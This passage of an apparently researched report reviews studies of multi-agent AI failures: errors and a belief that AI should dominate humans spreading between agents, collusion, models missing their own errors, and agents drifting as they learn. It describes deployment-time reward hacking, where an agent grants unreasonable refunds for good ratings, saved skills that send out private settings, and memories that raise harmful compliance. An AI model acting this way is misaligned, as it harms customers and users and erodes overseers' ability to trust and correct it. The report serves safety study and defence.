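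| Papadopoulos and colleagues | 6 coding agents, on various models | Everyone connected, or one agent in between | Spread varied by model and was low through the agent in between |
| *Share-Borne AI Virus* | 30, on one of four models | Agents exchanging work | The goal reached 60–80% of agents on GPT-5.6 Luna, 77–97% on Kimi-K2.6, and 90–100% on GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro |

The results of Niu and colleagues match R = m × p exactly, with p at one third, but this is largely due to the experiment's design. They gave each agent a reliability score for every source, and the model followed the scores in all 420 decisions. The experiment therefore checks the mechanism but doesn't estimate how often models accept errors in ordinary work. It also shows that differences between agents can limit how far an error spreads. In the fully connected group, R for the first agent was 1.67, but only a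 third of the other agents adopted the false answer, because the rest had more reliable sources.

Xie and colleagues found near-total spread after putting the outdated notice in the first agent's system instructions, which models are trained to treat as authoritative. The rates therefore show how widely an error spreads once one agent fully accepts it, but provide little evidence of how often agents do so. The error spread even in some groups that included a reviewing agent.

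Papadopoulos and colleagues found that agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B or Gemini 3 Flash could adopt the belief that AI should dominate humans, while those running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4 did not. Milder causes spread more widely. In one run, a group of Claude Haiku 4.5 agents with a coding task started a whale conservation project. A short warning about such ideas in each agent's instructions stopped almost all of the spread. This defence against persuasion is easy to add, but it probably wouldn't stop agents from passing on a wrong delivery date, because that looks like ordinary information.

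Papadopoulos and colleagues consider the present risk limited, which seems to conflict with the infection rates of 60–100% in *Share-Borne AI Virus*. The two experiments used mostly different models and different routes, and both used material that researchers had designed to spread. Neither gives a rate for accidental errors. The file-sharing attack was also fairly slow, reaching about one new agent every two time steps, apparently limited by how often agents exchanged work. Less frequent exchanges would give an operator more time to notice the attack, even if the agents were just as easy to mislead.

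### When groups correct errors

The comparison by Yu and colleagues is the best evidence that groups can absorb a mistake. When only one agent received the error, the others still had the correct material and could often overrule it. When every agent received it, none had an independent source to check it against, and accuracy fell further. That larger loss is closer to a common-cause failure than to an error spreading between agents. Using a stronger model didn't prevent it. The largest Qwen model was the most accurate when no errors were introduced, but its groups lost 21–33 percentage points when every agent got the wrong information.

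The loss of accuracy also depended on the workflow. When the shared input contained an error, accuracy with the 14-billion-parameter model fell from 38% to 8% in a fully connected group, but only from 34% to 28% in a group where agents gave each other feedback over a few rounds.

A message from one agent can lower another's risk of error as well as raise it. *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) models this change in risk based on what passed between the agents and whether the sender was right. Including this information generally improved predictions of which later agents would make errors.

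Agents need some connections to correct each other. In an illustrative calculation by Niu and colleagues, each of 32 agents is right 65% of the time alone and takes a majority vote with its contacts. An agent needs 16 contacts to be right 90% of the time. Suppose each affected agent exposes each contact to an error 0.12 times on average, and let R be the average number of errors that its contacts accept. If contacts accept a third of the errors they receive, R is 0.64 at 16 contacts and stays below 1 up to 24. If they accept two thirds, R is already 1.28 at 16 contacts, so no network can both reach 90% accuracy and keep R below 1. The 90% figure depends on agents making independent mistakes, which is doubtful when they are copies of one model.

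Asking agents to check their own work is less effective than checking claims against independent evidence. When Xie and colleagues told agents to review their output before sending it, the final result stayed clean in only 1–19% of runs where false claims were worded to sound official or urgent. They then added software that compared each claim with confirmed facts and held back the ones that failed. Averaged over all their attacks, including plainly stated claims, results stayed clean in 89–94% of runs with the software, compared with 32% for self-review. The software processed between 1.7 and 4.5 times as much text per successful task as self-review. When the researchers kept the checks but removed the software's ability to block messages or send them back, results stayed clean in only 3% of runs, about the same as with no defence.

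### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

A group of agents can fail even when each one does its own job properly and there is no initial fault to spread. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists miscoordination, conflict and collusion separately from network effects, its closest heading to the spread of failures.

Miscoordination occurs when agents with a common goal take actions that don't fit together. Suppose an $80 kettle arrives late and broken. The retailer's late-delivery agent and its damaged-goods agent each refund the customer in full. Each decision follows the policy and neither agent has received a false message, but the retailer has paid $160.

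Agents conflict when they have incompatible goals. A customer's agent might resubmit a refused claim hundreds of times in different words, while the retailer's agent keeps asking for more evidence. Both do what their owners want, but together they slow the system down for other customers.

Agents collude when they cooperate at someone else's expense. For example, pricing agents at two competing retailers might each find that matching the other's high price earns more than undercutting it. Customers would then pay more, even if neither retailer had asked for this. The agents wouldn't need a private channel, because they could see each other's prices. *Colosseum* (2026) is an early attempt to audit groups of cooperating agents for collusion.

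Preventing these failures can require keeping agents connected, even though separating them limits spread. Cutting the link between the two refund agents would stop one from misleading the other, but it would also make the double refund more likely, because neither could see what the other had paid.

### Why testing agents one at a time misses these failures

Suppose the retailer tests an agent alone and finds that it accepts 20% of false messages. That result doesn't depend on how many contacts the agent later has, but R is below 1 with four contacts and above 1 with six. Many tests don't measure p because they give the agent only clean tasks. The agents that Wu and colleagues tested looked safe on such tasks, taking harmful actions in at most 5% of cases.

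Both agents that paid for the kettle would also pass separate tests, since each made a correct decision. A pricing agent can't collude in a test with no competitor. Testing the agents together would help, but the retailer can only do that with agents it controls. Reid and colleagues warn that when agents from several organisations interact, failures can emerge that no single organisation's controls can reach.

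Kolt and colleagues see this as a general property of complex systems. They quote Herbert Simon's 1962 observation that even someone who knows the parts and the laws of their interaction can't easily infer how the whole will behave.

Measurements of individual agents can still help predict how errors spread if they cover faulty inputs and are combined with a map of the connections. Yu and colleagues measured how each agent in a workflow responded to errors, then combined the measurements in the order in which the agents worked. Their predictions of which conditions would let errors through most strongly had an average correlation of 0.84 with the measured results, compared with 0.47 for a method that ignored the intermediate steps. Their method was better at ranking conditions than at predicting the size of the effect, and it needed about 100 measurements per agent, taken while the whole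 group was running.

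## What changes when an organisation depends on the same agent in many places?

Processes that share an agent can fail together without exchanging any messages. If the model in the shared version of the refund agent misreads the handbook's rule on partial refunds, all five processes start paying the wrong amounts on the same day.

When an organisation relies heavily on an agent, staff who no longer decide cases also gradually lose the ability to do so. Switching the agent off then causes harm too.

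### Two reviewers with a shared blind spot

A common protection against mistakes is a second reviewer. Suppose two reviewers each miss 10% of errors. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. Now suppose 30% of each reviewer's misses have a shared cause, such as an ambiguous sentence in the handbook that both read the same way. They miss 3% of all errors together for that reason, and each misses another 7% for unrelated reasons. The share that both miss is about

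0.03 + 0.07² ≈ 0.035

or 3.5%, three and a half times what independence predicts.

More generally, suppose each of n reviewers misses a share q of errors, and a share β of those misses has a cause common to all the reviewers. The share of errors that every reviewer misses is then about βq + ((1 − β)q)ⁿ. Adding a third reviewer would lower this share only from 3.5% to 3.03%, and adding more could not bring it below 3%. Keeping two reviewers but halving β to 15% would lower it to 2.2%, so the retailer would gain more from rewriting the ambiguous sentence than from adding a third reviewer.

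In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) criticise organisations that multiply the small failure probabilities of separate components and then ignore the tiny result. Here, that multiplication would produce the 1% figure. The average also doesn't show that both reviewers miss every error that depends on the ambiguous sentence, so a fraudster who discovers this can succeed every time.

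### When a model checks a copy of itself

A second copy of the same model is a cheap reviewer, but it has the same training and parameters, so β is likely to be high. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested this with questions about medical images. Six models judged the same wrong answers without knowing which model had written them. All six were more likely to accept their own errors than other models' errors, with odds 2.3 to 8.5 times as high after adjusting for how lenient each checker was and how convincing each model's errors were. At those odds ratios, a checker that misses 10% of other models' errors would miss about 20% to 49% of its own. A copy would then let through two to five of the refund agent's 10 wrong decisions a day, compared with one for a different model.

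*QED* (2026), a paper on a system that writes mathematical proofs, reports the same problem. The checker ran in a separate session, so it couldn't see how the model had arrived at the proof, but it still often missed subtle flaws. The paper gives no figures for this.

The shared cause can also lie outside the model. In *Rosetta* (2026), where agents write software that predicts the performance of computer hardware, one specification included a component that the hardware design doesn't have. The code passed its check because it matched the faulty specification. A checker from another company would also have passed it if given only the specification. Comparing the specification with the original research paper before any agent wrote code would catch this kind of error.

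*Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) examined 249 failed submissions from agents that had written and checked engineering simulations. In 71 of them (28.5%), the code and the calculations used to check it shared an error or an untested assumption. This percentage is a share of failed submissions, while the 30% in the example is a share of one reviewer's misses, so their closeness is a coincidence.

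A copy of an agent can still be useful for checking its work. *VeriHarness* (2026) points out that a checker can concentrate on one claim, look up a source that the first agent ignored, or investigate why several attempts disagree. A model's own errors also aren't always the hardest for it to find. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), which used difficult mathematics, GPT-5 was better at spotting its own errors than errors by Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three models compared were best at catching errors by the weakest model. A company that upgrades its agent but keeps the old checker may therefore catch a smaller share of the errors that remain.

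### Do different models make different mistakes?

An organisation that relies on the same agent in many places could use another developer's model to check its work. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested this kind of check on 30 programs, tutorials and scripts containing 150 planted errors, all produced with Claude Opus 4.6. Two fresh sessions of Claude Opus 4.6 found 64 of the errors between them, while one session of that model and one of GPT-5.4 found 85. The two different models both missed the other 65, more than the 54 or so expected if their misses had been independent.

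Two GPT-5.4 reviews did almost as well as the mixed pair, so the improvement may come partly from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. Song also could not verify the same-model records against the raw output. The result is encouraging but needs to be replicated.

Larger studies find that different models share many mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen at random. This agreement was higher among more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

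Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for pairs of models whose errors overlap less. They compared patterns in text from 38 models, then scored each pair's shared wrong answers on ten benchmarks, with 0 meaning no more agreement than chance. The score fell from 0.167 for the pairs with the most similar patterns to 0.086 for the least similar. Choosing models with dissimilar text patterns might therefore roughly halve the excess agreement. Choosing models whose answers differed in meaning made almost no difference.

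Shared errors limit how accurate a vote among models can be. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but the vote often went to a wrong answer that more models had chosen.

In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson asked 27 people to write the same missile-defence program separately and found that the programs tended to fail on the same inputs. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by agents. On a million test inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many of the programs made the same geometric mistake, using the circle through three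 points when the task required the smallest circle containing them.

Letting three programs vote reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. But one program had 10,469 failures and the other 47 averaged about 173, so much of the gain came from outvoting that one program. The worst group of three still failed on 419 inputs, because at least two of its programs were wrong on each.

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) studied 224 programming problems and found a similar limit. Voting among five programs achieved 44% of the improvement that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently, and only 24% when one model had written all five.

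People also share errors, but perhaps less than models do. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three older models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. An employer that replaces a varied group of reviewers with several models may therefore find that the reviewers' errors are less independent, even if each model is more accurate than the people it replaces.

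The effect can extend beyond one employer. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the firms had ranked people at random, about 0.3% of applicants would have received no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% received none. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable for the job, so the gap overstates the harm. But an applicant whom one model misjudges is less likely to get a different result from another firm.

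### Lost practice and the cost of stopping

When an agent fails, an organisation can fall back on people only if it still employs them and they still know the work. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026) reviews research from several professions and concludes that long use of automation often erodes skill. The review has no new measurements, so it is better evidence that automation can erode skill than of how quickly this happens.

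At the retailer, a clerk who decides refunds all day learns which couriers lose parcels and which exceptions the handbook leaves out. After a year in another job, the clerk has forgotten some of this, and new employees never learn it. If the agent then fails, these people have to handle its hardest cases with little practice.

An organisation can lose the staff to do work by hand faster than it loses the skill. The retailer's five processes handle 10,000 cases a day. If each case took an employee five minutes, the work would need more than 100 full-time employees. The retailer could cut those jobs much faster than it could refill them.

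Switching the agent off then becomes harmful in itself. Suppose every undecided case costs the retailer $1 a day in complaints and lost business. The faulty agent loses $4,000 a day across the five processes, but stopping it costs $10,000. A manager who compares only these figures will leave it running, even if they are certain it is faulty. Some customers get the wrong decision while the agent runs, and all of them wait if it stops.

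If the retailer has kept enough trained people to decide 8,000 cases a day, stopping the agent costs $2,000, not counting their wages, and is worth it once the manager thinks a fault is more likely than not. With enough people for 9,600 cases, stopping costs $400 and is worth it at a 10% chance of a fault. Spare staff therefore shorten T, the time until someone stops the fault, because the manager can act on weaker evidence.

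This calculation still favours waiting too much, because it assumes that the fault won't get worse and leaves out harm to other people and harm that can't be undone.

### Are some accidents unavoidable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents* that some systems will eventually have serious accidents however well people run them. These systems are interactively complex, meaning that their parts affect each other in ways the designers did not plan and the operators can't understand at the time. They are also tightly coupled, meaning that each step follows quickly from the last, with so little slack that trouble spreads before anyone can intervene. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) summarises the result as minor failures that interact unexpectedly and end in catastrophe, even though each component seems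 to work as intended.

Perrow's leading example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open, the instruments gave contradictory readings, and the operators acted on a mistaken understanding of the reactor's condition.

Perrow's argument applies only to systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so confusion in one department seldom harms another. A dam is tightly coupled, but engineers understand the ways it can fail. Perrow thought that systems with both properties were unmanageable because complexity requires people on the spot who are free to improvise, while tight coupling requires everyone to follow a central plan at once. Extra safeguards may not help, since each adds parts that can interact.

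Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, replied by studying organisations that seemed to manage both. They found that aircraft carrier crews followed a strict hierarchy for routine work, but in an emergency authority moved to whoever had the relevant knowledge, and even a junior sailor could halt flight operations. These "high-reliability organisations" train constantly, check things repeatedly and encourage people to report their own mistakes.

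Neither view is easy to refute. Perrow expected accidents to be rare, so a long safe record doesn't contradict him. The Berkeley researchers chose organisations with good records, which makes it hard to separate skill from luck. In 1993 the political scientist Scott Sagan compared both theories with the history of American nuclear weapons and found enough close calls to side mainly with Perrow.

The best evidence on AI agents would come from comparing many companies that use the same agent with similar permissions. If companies that rehearse stopping the agent and investigate near misses had far fewer serious incidents, that would support the high-reliability view. Perrow's theory would gain support if those companies did no better and investigators kept finding that every part had worked as specified. The case of the two agents that each correctly refunded the same kettle shows that harm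 can occur even when every part works as specified, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

The 2026 incidents allow a rough judgement. OpenAI's agents turned a package service into a message board, which is the kind of interaction Perrow described. But the coupling was loose, since staff had about eight weeks to act. On-call staff with that junior sailor's authority could have stopped the runs.

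The deletion of PocketOS's database was tightly coupled because it took only nine seconds. The hosting provider later loosened the coupling by delaying deletions for 48 hours. Both cases fit the high-reliability view better, and they suggest that coupling is often a design choice. The main reason for doubt is that carrier crews have decades of practice with equipment that changes slowly, while a supplier can replace an agent's model several times a year.

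### The normalisation of deviance

Good practices can also decay. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called one process behind the 1986 loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* the "normalisation of deviance". People depart from a safety standard, nothing bad happens, and they gradually come to see the departure as normal. Engineers had seen hot gas erode the shuttle's rubber seals on earlier flights, but each safe return made it easier to approve the next launch.

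Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that AI companies are prone to the same process. Their September paper traces four mechanisms through *Challenger*, Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019:

- Production pressure makes people who urge caution prove that there is a danger, when others should have to prove that it is safe to proceed.
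- Past success gives false assurance.
- Structural secrecy, which results from the ordinary division of labour, keeps warnings from people who could act on them.
- Independent oversight erodes. At Boeing, the company's own employees did much of the certification work that the regulator nominally oversaw.

The weeks before the Hugging Face attack are a useful test of the analogy because there is a dated record of the warnings that staff received. Barkett and colleagues cite the incident when discussing false assurance, but OpenAI's account fits structural secrecy better because the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand what the agents' message board meant.

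Showing normalisation would require evidence that people knew the boundary had failed and saw earlier harmless runs as a reason to continue. The closest evidence is the on-call advice in June to let the test run, but the advice alone doesn't show why it was given.

Barkett and colleagues acknowledge a deeper weakness in the analogy. AI companies often have no settled standard for normal behaviour, so it is hard to say when they have departed from one, whereas NASA's engineers could inspect a seal and measure its erosion. The three historical cases also all ended in disaster. They show how the process can work, but estimating how often it leads to disaster would require studying organisations that had the same four mechanisms and no accident.

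A record without disasters is evidence of safety, though weaker than people tend to think, so the paper goes too far in calling the inference logically invalid. Before the *Challenger* disaster, the shuttle had flown 24 times without one. At the usual 95% confidence level, that record was compatible with a failure rate of up to about 12% per flight. Even this limit assumes unchanged conditions, and the forecast for the *Challenger* launch was below freezing. An agent's conditions change whenever someone replaces its model or adds a tool.

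Barkett and colleagues propose using successive versions of companies' safety policies to distinguish learning from the normalisation of deviance. Revisions should follow new safety information if companies are learning, but follow competitors' moves and become more permissive if they are normalising deviance. The test is worth running, but a rival's new model can bring both competition and safety information, which makes the two explanations hard to separate. The evidence may be clearer inside a single company, where records can show whether staff reviewed an agent's errors before widening its permissions or just had a deadline to meet.

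### Agents inside AI companies

AI companies are the clearest case of deep embedding, because they use agents to build the next agents. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. "Leads" refers to work at a level the company labels AL4, and people still supervise that work.

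In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that completes well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the work and set the research priorities.

These are the companies' own measurements, and they can't be compared with each other. The share of code written by AI is also weak evidence of who decided what the code should do. Anthropic used its own models to rate how much Claude leads, so a blind spot in the model could affect both the work and the rating.

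The same problem can affect safety work. METR, for example, relied on one of the attacking models to read the Hugging Face records. If a company uses the same model to write code, review it and look for misbehaviour, a mistake about what counts as dangerous could go unnoticed at all three stages.

The evidence on whether people could take over the agents' work is more reassuring for now. Help Net Security reported in September that more than half of OpenAI's successful agent tasks of four to eight hours still needed human intervention, which suggests that its researchers are keeping in practice. But stopping the agents would slow a company's research while its competitors continued, so the company would be under pressure to keep them running. The published figures don't show how large the slowdown would be. A company could find out by switching its agents off for a few days and recording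 how much work its researchers still complete.

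## How does an agent's behaviour change as it learns after deployment?

A company's agent may behave differently after a year of use, even if the supplier has never replaced the model, because the agent can save material from one task and use it in another. It gets better at its job if the saved material is sound. Otherwise its failure rate rises, and so does the daily loss, although nobody decided on the change. When this happens gradually, it is usually called drift.

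### Where an agent keeps what it learns

A lasting change can occur in any of the four components of θ in Shao and colleagues' formula: the model, memory, tools or workflow. Some of these are much easier to inspect than others.

| Store | A change the refund agent might make | How a person could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Training on past cases shifts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output | Only by testing, because nobody can read the parameters |
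| Memory | It saves a note that a full refund pleased a customer | By reading the note |
| Tools | It writes a script that calculates partial refunds | By reading and testing the script |
| Workflow | It stops looking up the order for claims under $20 | By comparing its steps with the approved procedure |

As well as memories of past events, many recent agents save "skills", which are written procedures, often with code attached, for the agent to follow when a job recurs.

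### The update loop

Numbering the tasks turns Shao and colleagues' update rule into a series:

θᵢ₊₁ = f(θᵢ, τᵢ, rᵢ)

Here τᵢ is the record of task i and rᵢ is the feedback on it. Each version of the agent builds on the previous one, so an early mistake can affect everything the agent learns later. The designer wants an f that maximises the total utility, Σ u(τᵢ, rᵢ). Utility here usually means performance on the task, so safety counts only if it affects the score.

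Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey dated 2 October, break f into smaller steps. Together with the task itself, they form a loop:

1. The agent acts on a task.
2. It receives feedback, such as a customer's rating.
3. It proposes one or more changes to its stores.
4. It selects one of them, or none.
5. It keeps the selected change, which then affects later tasks.

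Selecting which cases to remember can bias an agent even if everything it remembers is true. Suppose the refund agent pays 70% of its 2,000 daily claims and remembers every case that earns a high rating. High ratings come from 90% of the customers who get a refund and 20% of those who don't. The agent therefore remembers 1,260 refunds and 120 refusals, so refunds make up 70% of its decisions but 91% of its memory. If it then paid claims in the same proportion as its memory, it would pay 91% of them in the next round and 98% in the round after that. A real agent also reads the refund policy, so its refund rate would probably rise less than this, but its memory would still push it towards paying more claims. The bias comes from the refusals the agent didn't remember, so it could arise even if all 1,260 refunds were correct.

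The survey's general rule is that a change's success in one task is not enough to permit its wider use.

### A coding agent and a refund agent

The clearest early evidence on memory comes from Shao and colleagues' test of the coding agent SE-Agent, running on the model Qwen3-Coder-480B. The agent built up strategies over three rounds of standard programming problems. Shao and colleagues then asked it to write harmful software with and without those strategies in its input, keeping the model's parameters the same. Adding the strategies lowered its refusal rate from 99.4% to 54.4% and raised its rate of harmful completions from 0.6% to 20.6%. In the remaining 25% of cases with the strategies, the agent neither refused nor succeeded, so it attempted much more harm than it completed.

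Shao and colleagues also simulated 100 rounds of customer service with an agent that consulted its past cases. Every ten rounds, they gave it ten test queries. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when the rate of unsafe answers jumped. The logs show that between rounds 50 and 60 the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. From then on it treated refunds as a way to earn good ratings, which may explain the jump. Shao and colleagues call this deployment-time reward hacking, meaning that the agent finds a shortcut to a good score that works against the people it is supposed to serve.

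This was a single simulation with ten queries at each checkpoint, so the exact round at which the agent changed means little. The suddenness of the change matters more, because an employee who checked the agent at round 50 would have found nothing wrong.

To compare models, Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of past actions and ratings. In one, a medical agent told a user who had been shot to try deep breathing. None of the seven models gave an unsafe answer without the histories, but leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in more than 60% of cases when given them. The researchers wrote the histories to make a shortcut look successful, so the result shows how easily such a history misleads a model, but not how often an agent would develop one in ordinary work.

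### Harmless experience and harmful requests

The refund agent learned from a bad decision, but *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines whether an agent can become less safe when all its memories come from harmless tasks. The researchers tested seven models in agents that browsed websites or did simulated household chores. After the agents had built up memories, the researchers gave them harmful requests from three benchmarks and measured the attack success rate, which is the share of those requests the agent carried out.

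The rate rose in all 21 comparisons, by between 1.8 and 14 percentage points. On BrowserART, a benchmark for web agents, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate rose from 17% to 23%. Luck might partly explain a six-point rise in one model, but it is much harder to explain a rise in all 21 comparisons that way, even though they share models and memories.

Adding memories also makes the model's input longer, and long inputs can make models less reliable whatever they contain. Zhao and colleagues therefore ran a control in which they removed the memories and lengthened the agent's standing instructions by the same amount. They did this with agents that kept adding memories as they worked, so the rates with memories differ slightly from those in the first test. On BrowserART the attack success rates were:

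| Model | No memories | With memories | Same length, no memories |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

Length alone explains at most three points of any increase, so most of the effect must come from what the memories contain.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the decline in safety to agents learning only from tasks they completed. An agent that has met only harmless tasks has had no reason to refuse one, so its memory holds hundreds of completed tasks and no refusals. Consistent with this, GPT-4o carried out more harmful requests when it retrieved more memories for each task, although every memory was harmless. No model returned to its original level of safety during the test, and in runs of more than 800 steps safety continued to decline.

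The researchers also read the cases in which a memory had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. Most involved routine steps or steps that were harmless in their original setting, such as lighting something in a kitchen. But in 18% to 39% of the household cases, depending on the model, the agent had previously failed at the harmful task because it formatted its commands badly, and the memory had mainly taught it the correct format. Some of the measured decline in safety therefore came from the agent becoming more competent, and any training that made it better at its job might have had the same effect.

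If agents become less safe because their memory lacks refusals, adding some should help. Zhao and colleagues also gave the agents 50 harmful tasks and controlled whether they remembered refusing them, completing them or a mixture. Memories of completed harmful tasks made the agents steadily less safe. Memories of refusals largely prevented the rise in attack success, even when mixed with completions, but the agents failed more harmless tasks because they refused some of them. For example, a refund agent that remembers rejecting a fraudulent claim for a broken kettle might also reject a genuine one.

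### Results on newer models

Developers have since replaced most of the models in these experiments. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* repeated the 40-case memory test in early 2026 on 11 models, most of them newer. In the customer service cases, GPT-5.2 went from 0% unsafe answers without the histories to 100% with them, and ten of the 11 models reached at least 90%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, in its reasoning mode, stayed at 0% in all four fields. Each percentage is based on about ten cases, but a change from 0% to 100% is still large.

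Claude's result also shows that relying on one test is dangerous. The same model, though perhaps in a different mode, became less safe in Zhao and colleagues' experiments. Resisting a tempting history of refunds seems to be a different skill from refusing a harmful request after a long run of harmless work.

More recently, *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.3 and Kimi K2.5 as personal assistants. Each agent worked with 89 files about a fictional user, including emails, calendars and financial records. It did ordinary tasks and could revise its instructions, memory procedures or tools. It received feedback on whether it had completed a task but never on whether it had done so safely, much like a customer's rating. The researchers then stopped the learning, gave the agent new tasks, all of which it could complete safely, and compared it with a copy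 that had never learned.

The agents that had learned completed more tasks than their unchanged copies in all but one comparison. They also had safety failures that the copies did not, such as giving someone access information that the task didn't require. However, Das and colleagues deliberately searched for such failures by rewriting tasks to bring them out and choosing safety tests that the unchanged copy passed. Their results show that 2026 models can fail in this way without an attacker, but not how often they would.

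### Changes to the model, tools and workflow

When an agent retrains its own model, its safety tends to decline gradually. *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) tracked three models, from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, through 500 steps of self-training. The models refused 96–99% of harmful requests at the start and about 70–75% at the end, with most of the decline in the first 200 steps. Shao and colleagues found a similar downward trend in the self-training system Absolute-Zero, even though its training data contained nothing explicitly harmful, so screening the data for dangerous content would not have caught the problem.

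An agent can also act unsafely by reusing a tool it made for an earlier task. In another experiment by Shao and colleagues, agents first solved a harmless task, for which they could write and save a tool, and then faced a similar task where security mattered. Across eight models, 65.5% of the second attempts were unsafe. In 34.5% of all second attempts, the saved tool was flawed. In another 31%, the tool was sound, but the agent used it without a check that the new task needed. One agent wrote a tool that removed names and phone numbers from customer data and later used it on medical records, where it left in ages and postcodes that could identify patients.

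Shao and colleagues used a program called AFlow to search for the arrangement of steps that solved the most coding problems. Under the winning workflow, which wrote three answers and chose among them, refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and harmful completions rose from 54.4% to 83.1%. The selection step favoured detailed answers, and the most detailed answer to a harmful request is often the most harmful one. A manager reviewing this workflow would probably have approved it, because its steps look harmless.

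### When learning makes an agent safer

An agent that updates itself does not necessarily get worse. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* also reports an experiment in which agents built with OpenClaw spent 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and could rewrite their own core instructions. The researchers gave the instructions one agent had written for itself to agents on four models and tried 30 prompt injection attacks. The number of successful attacks fell from 16 to 10 for Qwen3-32B and from seven to four for DeepSeek-V3.2. It fell by one for each of the other two models, which could easily be chance.

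The agents seem to have learned caution because other Moltbook users kept discussing it. Of the forum's 100 most popular posts, 38 were about safety or attacks. The agents might have learned something other than caution from a forum full of tips for closing cases quickly.

Designers can also build correction into the learning process. *Skill-V* (2026) gives each skill a contract, a set of observable criteria for whether the skill worked as intended. When new experience contradicts a skill, the system revises it. A contract that caps refunds at the order total could expose the refund agent's faulty script the first time it refunded more than that. Such a check finds faults that someone thought to describe, so it would help less with a rule that gets good ratings and breaks no written criterion.

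In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how much such checks can achieve. They tested four agent products, including Claude Code and OpenClaw, with various methods for saving skills. In each episode, an agent did nine malicious and nine harmless tasks, then three more harmless ones in a fresh session that kept only the saved skills. In one example, a user has the agent set up a script that sends a project's private settings to an outside address, and asks it to save this as the standard method. When someone asks for an ordinary set-up much later, the agent sends out the private settings again.

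All 21 combinations of agent and method saved unsafe skills, and 15 carried harm into a fresh session. On OpenClaw, checking skills when the agent saved and retrieved them cut the rate of harm in that session from 21.3% to 4.0%. The checks sometimes removed steps that later tasks needed, so Mao and colleagues built a gentler version, which still cut harm by 16 points and kept usefulness within 1.3 points of the unprotected agent. Half the learning tasks were malicious, so a normal business should expect less harm even without the checks. Every agent also ran on the same model, MiniMax-M2.7. The reduction is still encouraging because the checks didn't stop the agent from learning.

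### How harmless information becomes unsafe

The survey by Chen and colleagues explains that checking the content of a memory may not be enough, because the same words can gain authority depending on where an agent uses them. For example, an agent has no reason to trust the sentence "for this user, choose the fastest option even if it costs more" when it appears on a web page. The same sentence becomes a preference in memory and a rule in a skill, and in a workflow it can direct many later tasks. If it fills in part of a payment request, the agent spends money based on it.

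For example, the retailer's agent might remember paying a full refund for a chipped mug after the courier admitted fault. To save space, it might later shorten this to "full refund for chipped mugs" and, when it next revises its workflow, add a step that pays such claims without looking up the order. The original record was accurate and the refund was right. The harm comes from dropping the condition about the courier and then turning a description of one case into an instruction for all of them.

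Chen and colleagues propose a framework called SAVER for tracing such changes. It asks five questions, which for the mug would have these answers:

- **Substrate:** where does the information sit? It moves from the memory to the workflow.
- **Adaptation:** what operation changed it? The agent summarised it and then moved it.
- **Violation:** which safeguard was lost? The limit to cases where the courier was at fault.
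- **Exposure:** where does the problem become visible? In payments to customers who weren't entitled to them.
- **Response:** what can contain or repair it? Someone can block the payments, but also has to remove the new step and correct the summary.

SAVER organises an investigation but doesn't prevent anything by itself. Its most practical idea is to separate permission to store something from permission to act on it. The retailer might let the agent remember any case but require a new check before a memory can change a payment. Accurate memories need this check too. The survey cites a benchmark in which true facts about a user made a harmful request look legitimate.

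### Undoing what an agent has learned

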